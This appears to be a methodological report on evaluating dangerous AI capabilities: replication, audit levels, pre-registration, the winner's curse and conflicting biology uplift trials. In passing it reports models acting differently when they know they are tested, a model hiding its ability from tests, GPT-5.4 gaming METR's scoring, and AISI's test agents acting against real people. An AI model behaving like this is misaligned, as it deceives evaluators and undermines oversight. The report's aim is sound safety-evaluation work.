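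A small experiment suggests that the effect of telling a model it is being tested can change quickly between models. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days, used one task, and measured conduct rather than ability. Still, evaluators could use the same design for capability tests by running each test with and without an obvious sign that it is a test and comparing the scores.

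A model that hid an ability whenever it recognised a test, and recognised 80% of tests, would fool both of two evaluators 64% of the time if its chances of recognising each test were independent, and more often if the same clues gave both tests away. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more generally that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### A scale of independence

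Some repetitions remove many of these common faults, and others remove almost none.

| What somebody does | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Re-analyses the original data | Wrong calculations, wrongly scored runs, results that depend on one choice of analysis | Bad luck, poor tasks, weak elicitation |
| Reviews the method | Tasks that don't measure the ability, gaps in coverage | Bad luck, mistakes in running the test |
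| Re-runs the test with the same team | Bad luck | The team's habits, poor tasks |
| Re-runs the test with a new team | Bad luck, mistakes in running the test, selective reporting | Flaws in the shared tasks and instructions |
| Uses the same method with new tasks and a new team | Leaked answers, broken or unrepresentative tasks | Flaws in the method |
| Uses a new method with a new team | Most faults of the original evaluation | Limits on every outsider's access, a model that hides its ability in any test |

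Steps near the top of the table are often still worth taking because they require little work. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Staff then read the runs and found that the model had gamed the scoring in some of them. Excluding those successes cut the estimate to about six hours and required no new runs.

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) groups outside work by its purpose. Confirmation checks the developer's own evaluation by re-running it, reviewing its method or examining the argument from the results to the safety claim. Robustness work tests the same claim with methods the outside party chooses. In supplementation, outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff for its own tests, so this doesn't produce a separate result.

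The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far below a capability threshold, while a model near or above the threshold may also need robustness work. This fits the running example, where one clean study is enough if the starting probability of danger is low, so it may only be necessary to confirm that the developer ran that study properly. If the starting probability is 10%, the developer needs a second result that doesn't share the first one's faults.

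Before publicly releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible and tested the result. It asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the largest developers have the necessary computing infrastructure and expertise. OpenAI changed the final procedure on their advice. But a developer can't recall published weights, so an independent replication would have been especially valuable.

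Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate whole audits instead of single tests. An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors run their own tests on one system but largely trust what the company tells them. An AAL-2 audit takes months and costs about $1 million or more. The auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations, interview staff and check that they are testing the same model the company deploys.

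At AAL-3, auditors have full access to the company's models and monitor it for years. At AAL-4, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them, and several teams "with no shared dependencies" check its claims. Brundage and colleagues estimate each level would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they judged that neither was feasible yet. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

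A higher assurance level doesn't necessarily mean a more independent test. Auditors who repeat the developer's evaluations at AAL-2 can expose sloppy work or selective reporting, but they may also repeat any flaw in the tasks. An AAL-1 audit that uses the auditors' own tasks could find that flaw, though its short schedule makes it more likely to miss other problems. Decision-makers should therefore ask for the audit's level and a list of everything its tests share with the developer's.

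### Whether an outsider could repeat the work

To make such a list, outsiders need to know what the developer did. Reed and colleagues checked the three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting standard. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question from its tests, full details of elicitation or specific findings that would have overturned its conclusion.

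An outsider therefore couldn't have re-run those evaluations from the reports alone. A biologist couldn't judge whether the tasks resembled real weapons work without seeing example questions, and a second team couldn't tell whether it was repeating a weak set-up or improving on it without the elicitation details.

Reporting hasn't clearly improved since. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies averaged 40 out of 100. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Their main example from 2026 is the disclosure for Claude Mythos Preview, which they call the most cooperative they could observe. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI and another British institute published their own evaluations. But Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk assessment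 and relied substantially on internal methods, so outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

According to OpenAI's playbook, an evaluation report should name the claim under test, describe the tasks, and specify the exact model, tools, supporting software and safeguards. It should also give the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money, and explain how testers elicited the model's abilities and checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and signs that the model recognized the test. A reader with these details for two evaluations could see most of what they have in common. However, OpenAI allows exceptions for security and confidentiality, which could exclude much of a report on biological weapons.

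### Reviewing dangerous materials in confidence

Developers have a serious reason to withhold some material. A realistic test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons may contain hazardous information, and a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard is useful to attackers. Publishing such material so that anyone could repeat the test might do more harm than a faulty evaluation would.

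This is a strong argument against publishing everything but a weak one against independent replication, because a new team with its own method needs access to the model, not to the developer's questions. The team also has reason to keep its own questions secret, since a developer that saw them could train the next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in use.

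For reviews and re-runs, where outsiders do need the original materials, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose controlled review. Their plan covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and sorts safety claims into three tiers. By default, researchers would publish everything needed to repeat the test. If publishing the materials would be dangerous, they would show them to a confidential panel, which would publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. If they couldn't show the materials to a panel either, they could mention the result as context but couldn't use it to claim that a model was below a threshold or fit for release.

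The panel would have five to seven members, drawn from government AI institutes and universities with no ties to the developers. They would serve fixed three-year terms, recuse themselves if they had worked with the researchers in the past five years, and leave a record of every file they opened. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to similar arrangements, such as ethics boards that read patients' records and security teams that examine software flaws before public disclosure.

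The proposal rebuts the claim that nobody outside the company can examine dangerous materials. It is less convincing as a substitute for a second evaluation, because a panel that reads prompts and scoring rules is reviewing the method. The panel can spot a badly designed task but can't tell whether the result was luck. Such reviews would also be slow to expand. The pilot would handle at most five papers a year, and developers announce most safety claims in their own reports, which never go to a conference.

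The plan also depends on a small number of trusted hosts. AISI, one of the candidates, had to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations in 2026 after AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people. It could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, after tightening its security, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer that needed an outside cyber test during the pause would have had fewer hosts to choose from.

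Governments and developers could apply the strictest part of the proposal without waiting for NeurIPS, by ignoring, in release decisions, any clean result that no qualified outsider has been able to examine. In the running example, if a developer kept one of its two clean results entirely secret, only the other would count, so the probability of danger would stay at 2.4% and the pause would continue.

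## Fixing the analysis in advance and discounting a striking first result

Two evaluators with separate staff, tasks and funding can still both produce misleading results if each chooses its analysis after seeing the data. The error rates calculated so far assume that every study gives one verdict, but a real evaluation produces many numbers, and somebody has to choose which one counts as the result.

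### Choices that change the verdict

Each study in the running example misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. Suppose the testers measure three outcomes (how many novices finish, how good their work is and how long they take), each with that miss rate independently. If the developer can report whichever outcome looks clean, a dangerous model passes unless all three show the danger, so the miss rate rises from 20% to 49%. The probability that a model with a clean report is dangerous is then 5% instead of 2.4%. Outcomes measured on the same people are usually correlated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

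The comparison group matters just as much. If 40% of novices succeed with the new model and 20% succeed with the internet alone, the uplift is 20 percentage points. If the comparison group can use last year's model and 35% succeed, the uplift is five points. Both figures are correct, so a developer that chooses the comparison group after seeing the results can choose the figure that supports the conclusion it wants.

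The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. A model that solves a task on one attempt in five will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, so a tester could truthfully report either 20% or 89%.

Testers can also change the grader, the prompt or the rule for discarding bad runs, and with AI models each new try takes seconds and costs pennies. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. Vaccaro ran the experiment in 2,430 versions, which differed in the model, system prompt, questions, treatment of outliers and other choices. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could have reported three models from different families that all agreed, and readers would have taken this for a robustness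 check.

Even an honest tester may keep adjusting a set-up until the result looks sensible and then stop, in which case the choice of method depends on the result.

### OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early uplift study whose conclusion depended on one such choice. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly assigned half of the experts and half of the students to use GPT-4 as well, making four groups of 25. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one.

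Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard people found it.

GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and the average completeness score by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. OpenAI saw no clear effect on the other three measures. It reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

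The lack of significance came from a correction for multiple tests. OpenAI compared the groups on every measure for every task, among both experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 were useless and the tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.001. But the lower threshold also means that real effects are missed much more often. With 25 people per group, an effect that a single test would detect 80% of the time would pass the corrected threshold only about a quarter of the time.

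In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that if it had looked only at total accuracy, and so made no correction, the difference would have been significant.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, based his criticism on that footnote. He argued that researchers use Bonferroni when they are searching many outcomes without a clear hypothesis, but OpenAI had an obvious one, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and needed only one test of it. He thought the company had hidden a real effect, probably by accident, by doing the opposite of p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant). He asked for a larger study of experts with a single pre-registered test. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported the same objection and raised another about scoring. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early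 mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

Marcus is right that the correction was a poor fit for the question, and OpenAI wrote that misses may be far worse than false alarms in this kind of test. But some of Marcus's evidence has the same weakness as the analyses he warns about. He noted that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, against one of 25 without it, and called this a fourfold increase. He picked that task out of five after seeing the results. Even if it had been the only task, chance would put at least four of the five high scorers in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also compared the experts' improvement on all five tasks to five coins landing the same way, a one-in-32 event. But the same people did all five tasks, so a slightly abler group would tend to score higher on all of them.

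Total accuracy was probably the best main outcome, but anyone who chooses it now already knows it gives a significant result. OpenAI's account mentions no pre-registered plan that could settle which outcome was the main one. The words "at most" are also hard to defend, because a non-significant result does not set an upper limit on the effect. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points was only just significant on its own, the 95% confidence interval would extend to about 1.9 points.

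Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. Readers of the GPT-4 study would then have seen both results together.

### What pre-registration has done in medicine

Pre-registration means filing the hypothesis, main outcome and planned analysis with a third party before anybody sees the results. Medicine has used it longest, and the best-known evidence for it comes from heart research.

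*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication. Twelve of the later trials also found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so nearly half could have announced a success if their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results.

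The comparison can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000, because the later trials were all registered and the earlier ones were not. Ordinary heart care improved, for instance, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. And 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so researchers probably registered most of those 18 with the trial already under way. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change.

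Other comparisons are less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that pre-registered studies had larger samples but no fewer positive results and no smaller effects.

One reason may be that researchers often depart from their plans. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared 389 published trials with their registry entries. A third had changed the main outcome, most often by dropping the registered one or no longer labelling it as the main one. Trials with a changed outcome reported effects about 16% larger than the others, although the gap almost disappeared without the trials that had more than two groups. The study had excluded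 92 of its initial 559 trials because the researchers registered them only after finishing. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 23 of 101 trials had switched their main outcome, and that none of the 23 articles mentioned the switch.

A registered plan therefore helps mainly when somebody compares it with the final report. It makes a switch visible, but it can't stop one.

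AI research has fewer mechanisms for fixing an analysis in advance. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals don't require pre-registration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes an item on whether an evaluation had a verifiable, timestamped plan. Some teams pre-register anyway, as Active Site did for its laboratory trial.

### What the plan has to fix

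Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents covers many of the choices that could change a verdict. Together with the points that matter specifically for dangerous capabilities, a plan should fix:

- the claim under test, the capability threshold it bears on, and the smallest effect that would matter
- one main outcome, and the result that would count as danger, as safety or as neither
- the comparison group and what its members may use
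- the number of participants or tasks, and when testing stops
- the exact model version, with or without its safeguards
- the full wording of prompts, the tools, and the budget in tokens, time and attempts
- the graders and their rubric, including the version and prompt of any AI grader and what happens when graders disagree
- the treatment of refusals, unreadable answers, dropouts and runs in which the model cheated
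- any correction for multiple tests
- how far the testers may improve elicitation once they have started

If testers count refusals as failures, they can mistake a model that refuses a task for one that can't do it. An attacker who gets around the refusals would then be able to use the ability that the test missed.

The plan should also disclose the pilot work behind it. Vaccaro sees nothing wrong with trying fifteen prompts before registering one, but readers need to know about it, because the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected answer.

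Disclosure relies on the testers' honesty, though, and registering late is unusually easy with AI models. A tester with access to a finished model can run the whole evaluation in an afternoon and then register the version that gave the result they wanted, whereas a drug company can't see a trial's results until patients have taken the drug.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers who use language models to label data settle their procedure on existing models, register it, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks where the true effect was zero. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. In about 73% of cases, a set-up that produced a false result on one model did not produce one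 on the next. In a pre-registered test on a new model, six of seven false results disappeared.

A developer could use this approach by registering its evaluation plan while the new model is still in training. But prompts and tools tuned to an earlier model may not bring out the new one's full ability, and if the plan forbade adjusting them, the evaluation could miss a dangerous capability.

### Improving elicitation midway

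Walsh describes a study by the research organisation RAND in which small teams planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot. Partway through, the researchers saw that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features, so they added a team with much more experience of language models. That team scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding teams. Its members were also good at reading the technical literature, so better use of the chatbot can't be the only explanation for the higher score. Without a rule set in advance, researchers could defend either including such a team in the main result or leaving it out.

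*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of AI-written content, offers a simple model for fixing an analysis in advance. The researchers treated all the cases they had already examined as practice material. Before the formal test, they fixed the data, grader, scoring and stopping point, and limited how many times they could change the system. They kept a record of every failed attempt. They could not tune the system on the formal test data and then present the same data as fresh confirmation.

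For a capability evaluation, testers could improve the set-up on practice tasks for a fixed number of days, freeze it, and run it on tasks they haven't used. If they later find a better set-up, they would test it on a fresh set of tasks and report both scores. In an uplift study, each retest requires new participants, who are expensive to recruit, so most of the improvement has to happen in a pilot.

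The rule that testers fix the analysis in advance should be looser for changes that strengthen the test. If a better set-up lets the model solve fresh tasks, the model has the ability, even if the testers thought of the set-up late. They should be able to keep looking for better set-ups until the deadline. Changes that can only lower the score, such as cutting the token budget or dropping tasks the model has solved, should need a reason that an outsider accepts.

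### A secure registry

Publishing the plan for a test of biological-weapons capability can be as risky as publishing the test itself. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose that government institutes such as Britain's AISI and its American counterpart run a secure registry with restricted access. Developers and researchers would submit their plans to it, and independent reviewers would check the method before data collection began. Legitimate auditors could later see what the testers had planned. Vaccaro and colleagues also want funders to make pre-registration a condition of grants, and the institutes to keep secure records of results from different developers.

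The registry might be most useful for counting the studies that developers start. If a developer ran five evaluations and reported only the two clean ones, the institute would know that three results were missing.

Judging by medical registries, testers would probably ignore many of their plans if an institute only stored them. The institute should therefore compare each plan with the final report and publish any difference it safely can. Review would also take time, and an outside tester may have only ten business days with a model. A standing plan would help, because the institute would review a method once and testers would reuse it for each new model, registering only the changes.

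### Why striking results shrink

Pre-registration limits the choices testers can make, but it doesn't reduce the effect of luck. A striking first result is therefore likely to overstate the truth even when testers follow their plan exactly.

Suppose the model in the invented study really raises novices' success rate from 20% to 30%, an uplift of 10 points. With 50 people per group, the error due to chance is often as large as the effect itself. The measured uplift must reach roughly 17 points to be statistically significant, so a study that measures the true value of 10 points falls short. A study reaches significance only if chance adds at least seven points, and the studies that do report an average uplift of about 22 points, more than double the true value.

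This is effect inflation, or the winner's curse, and it gets worse as power falls. If the true uplift is 20 points, the same study has much more power, and its significant results average about 26 points, only 1.3 times the true value.

Nobody knows the true effect in a real study, so the inflation has to be estimated from many studies together. van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, used 23,551 randomised trials from the Cochrane database, a large collection of reviews of medical evidence. For each trial they calculated the z-value, which is the measured effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance). A z-value of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. Each z-value has two parts:

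z = (true effect ÷ standard error) + luck

Van Zwet and colleagues took the spread of z-values in the database and removed the spread expected from chance alone, which let them estimate how large the true effects were relative to their standard errors. Most were small. The median trial had only a 13% chance of detecting its true effect, although researchers usually plan for 80% or 90%.

By one estimate, a result that is only just significant, with a p-value of 0.05, typically overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (2023), van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues found that among trials with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, half overstate the effect by at least 56%, and a quarter by at least 181%. For p-values below 0.001, the median overstatement is only 16%.

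### Discounting a doubling

Suppose a pre-registered uplift study finds that a model doubles novices' success rate, with a p-value of 0.05. To discount this ratio, a statistician first takes its logarithm, which puts "no effect" at zero and makes a doubling as far from zero as a halving.

- The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69.
- Dividing by 1.7 gives 0.41.
- Converting back gives a ratio of about 1.5.

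The best guess is therefore that the model makes novices about 1.5 times as likely to succeed. Van Zwet and colleagues recommend a fuller method, shrinkage, which averages over all the true effects that could have produced the result and gives about 1.55. It pulls weak results strongly towards no effect and leaves very strong ones almost unchanged.

In the invented study, 20% of novices succeeded with the internet alone and 40% with the model, so the discounted success rate with the model is nearer 30%. To detect that smaller difference with 80% power, the next study would need about 290 people per group instead of 82. A developer that plans the second study around the first estimate will probably make it far too small, and then be reassured when it fails to find an effect.

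Readers need to know how precise the first study was to decide how much to discount its result. Vaccaro and colleagues list a trial in which people drafted plans to acquire biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 produced a statistically significant 2.5-fold uplift, but the number of participants is unpublished. Without the sample size or an exact p-value, nobody outside the company can tell whether 2.5 should shrink to 2.4 or to 1.7.

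An effect can still be dangerous after discounting. Van Zwet and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of two ways to guide treatment for septic shock. The new method appeared to cut the death rate by 25%, but the result just missed statistical significance, and the researchers concluded that the method had not reduced deaths. Shrinkage lowers the estimated benefit to about 16% but still gives a 91% probability that the method helps. A developer would make the same mistake, with more at stake, if its estimate of uplift just missed significance and it reported that the model made no difference.

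### When a repeat fails

van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, used the Cochrane data to calculate what happens when researchers repeat a study exactly, with the same number of people and the same true effect.

| P-value of the first study | Chance that it has the direction right | Chance that an exact repeat is significant | Size of repeat needed for an 80% chance |
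|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93% | 29% | 16 times the first |
| 0.01 | 98% | 44% | 5 times |
| 0.005 | 99% | 50% | 3.6 times |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.9 times |

The 29% is low partly because the first estimate sits on the significance line. Even if that estimate were exactly right, a repeat would land above the line only half the time. The first estimate is usually too high, so the true chance is lower than half.

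After a first result with a p-value of 0.05, about seven in ten exact repeats will "fail", even though the first study almost certainly had the direction right. Even then, the combined evidence may be stronger than the first study's alone. Suppose a second team repeats the invented study, and 15 of 50 novices succeed with the model, against 10 of 50 without it. The p-value is 0.25, which many people would call a failed replication. But across both studies, 35 of 100 succeeded with the model and 20 of 100 without it, and the p-value falls from 0.03 for the first study alone to about 0.02. The second study lowers the estimated uplift from 20 points to 15 but strengthens the evidence that there is some uplift. If the second team ran its study only because the first result was striking, the second study's own estimate of 10 points is the safer guide to the size of the uplift.

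A repeat refutes the first study if it is large enough for its confidence interval to exclude any effect that would matter. The second study's interval runs from about -7 to 27 points, so it excludes very little. A policy of cancelling a warning whenever a same-sized repeat isn't significant would cancel most true warnings whose first result was near the significance threshold.

### Where the medical figures may not fit

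Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues warn against applying their numbers directly to other fields, but expect the same pattern wherever studies are small relative to the effects they are meant to detect. Uplift studies fit that description. OpenAI's study had 50 experts and 50 students, about as many participants as the median trial in one large survey of the Cochrane database, which had 91.

Automated tests often don't need this discount. When a model answers thousands of independent questions and scores 30 points above its predecessor, luck explains almost none of the gap, so dividing it by 1.7 would make no sense. Any doubt about such a result is about the questions, the grader or the elicitation.

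The true effects may also be larger in AI uplift studies than in medicine. Most new treatments improve only slightly on existing care, which is why the Cochrane figures imply such a large discount. AI models improve quickly, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists one study in which 57 novices were about four times as accurate with AI on computer-based biology tasks. If effects like that are common, a factor of 1.7 is too large. A discount based on uplift studies would be better, but there are too few of them to calculate one. The Cochrane database probably also omits some disappointing trials, in which case inflation in medicine is higher than the published figures.

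An exact repeat is rarely possible with AI either. By the time a second team has recruited its participants, it will often be testing a newer model, so a larger effect may mean only that the model has improved.

Shrinkage corrects for luck but not for other biases in a study. Weak elicitation biases a capability estimate downwards, sometimes by far more than a factor of 1.7, as with GPT-4 Turbo's first score on software flaws. The true figure may therefore be higher than the measured one, so an evaluator who discounts a striking result for luck should also consider how much better prompts, tools and training might have raised it.

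## Weighing studies that disagree, with biology trials as the example

Researchers have run more controlled trials on whether AI helps people with hazardous biology than on any other dangerous capability, and the results disagree. In one study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. In another, with many of the same models, AI made no significant difference. An evaluator has to work out whether a gap like this comes from chance, study design or real differences between models.

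### The laboratory trial

In its eight-week laboratory trial, Active Site randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, the novices worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block risky requests, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

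The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is compatible with AI more than doubling novices' success rate or cutting it by about three-quarters.

The other results mostly favoured AI. The AI group did better at growing human cells, 69% to 55%, but the difference narrowly missed significance even on a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 80% to 62.5%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. But people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other, so this comparison is no longer fully random.

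Active Site divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was also ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people did all the steps and had to pass the earlier ones to reach the later ones. A small early lead would therefore carry through to most of the steps that followed.

Because so few people finished, Active Site also combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. The estimated effect of AI was to multiply the success rate by 1.32 for the core tasks and by 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind. The 1.42 estimate has a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, with an 86% probability that AI helps. Active Site ran this analysis after seeing the results, and the 1.42 is for a hypothetical task. It is useful as a best guess, but it shouldn't replace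 the main result.

Active Site changed its plan several times. Early in the trial, it loosened the intermediate targets for two tasks. It also switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers, and it lowered the pass mark for another task after the sessions had ended. It made these changes before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, so it couldn't have chosen them to favour either result.

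### The computer-based study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Some participants could use several AI models, while others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% after statistical adjustment, or roughly three and a half times. The widely quoted figure of "4.16 times as accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

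AI didn't help on one set, a long virology design problem, where the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave all participants the key scientific paper, which left less for the models to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this exception is hard to interpret.

The study had 57 participants, but most of its evidence on written questions comes from ten of them. Those ten had no science background and did the six sets of written questions, switching between having AI and not having it from one task to the next. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each. A different ten people might have used the models quite differently on the written questions.

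AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. A participant could do well on many of the questions by copying the model's answer, so the study measures something between a benchmark score and what a person could do in a laboratory.

### Smaller trials and company trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to make a protein, a routine procedure that takes about three days. Half of them could use OpenAI's o1 model.

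RAND's 2024 study compared teams planning a biological attack on paper. Anthropic has reported trials of several of its models with novices and trained biologists. The comparison group in every trial below had the internet but no AI.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
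| RAND, 2024 | 15 small teams | Written attack plan | No significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Novices, number unpublished | Written plan | Scores 2.5 times as high, significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Biologists with doctorates | Written virology task | Scores 1.97 times as high |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 33 biologists with doctorates | Written plan | Average score of 0.64, against 0.37, significant |

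The Los Alamos trial was far too small to show much. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The paper gives the internet group's total after second attempts as three successes out of five, but its description of the attempts adds up to two.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't rely on significance tests at all, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They prefer to record in detail where participants get stuck and how the model helps. Such records can show a developer which safeguards to build. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often its evidence would mislead it, which a description of ten people can't show.

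*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a much larger, paper-based planning study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. One group planned with the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Using criteria set before the study, Amazon confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 also reported no significant uplift in biology.

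### Whether any study replicates another

None of these trials replicates another, because no two test the same claim. Participants worked at a laboratory bench, answered questions or wrote plans. Some had never studied science and others had doctorates. The models ranged from those available in the summer of 2023 to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Counting how many trials found significant uplift and how many didn't would be meaningless, because each total would combine results on different questions.

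The two largest novice studies from 2025 are the easiest to compare, because both used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Could the gap between their results be chance? A simple test compares their odds ratios:

- In the laboratory trial, the odds of success were 4 to 73 with AI and 5 to 71 without it, for a ratio of 0.78. The computer-based ratio was 4.16.
- The natural logarithms of these ratios are −0.25 and 1.43, which differ by 1.68.
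- Their standard errors are about 0.69 and 0.24. Squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root gives 0.73 for the difference.
- The difference is therefore about 2.3 standard errors. Chance would produce one at least that large about 2% of the time if AI had the same effect in both studies.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, and so is a change between model generations, because the models tested overlap. The main remaining candidate is study design, especially the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. If so, both studies can be right about the tasks they tested.

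The same test gives a different answer for the two laboratory studies. The Los Alamos odds ratio of 6 is far from 0.78, but with ten participants a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in five, so it needs no deeper explanation.

The research teams also overlapped. A researcher at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, co-wrote the computer-based study and sat on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough of Active Site's trial. The committee didn't know who had access to AI, so the overlap probably didn't bias the result. But it shows how few people do this work and how hard it would be to find a completely separate team for a replication.

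### Separating design from progress

To find out whether a newer model is more dangerous, researchers need to change the model and keep everything else the same. Anthropic's trials also changed the participants. The first trial used novices, and the later ones used biologists, who score better without help. The ratio of scores with AI to scores without it fell from 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5 and about 1.7 for Mythos Preview, but this doesn't show that the models became less useful. When the comparison group scores 0.37 out of 1, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 2.7.

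The best design tests an old and a new model in the same trial, with participants randomly assigned to each. METR notes that most of the cost of a laboratory trial is fixed, so adding another model is easy once researchers have recruited the participants. Each group still needs enough people for a useful comparison.

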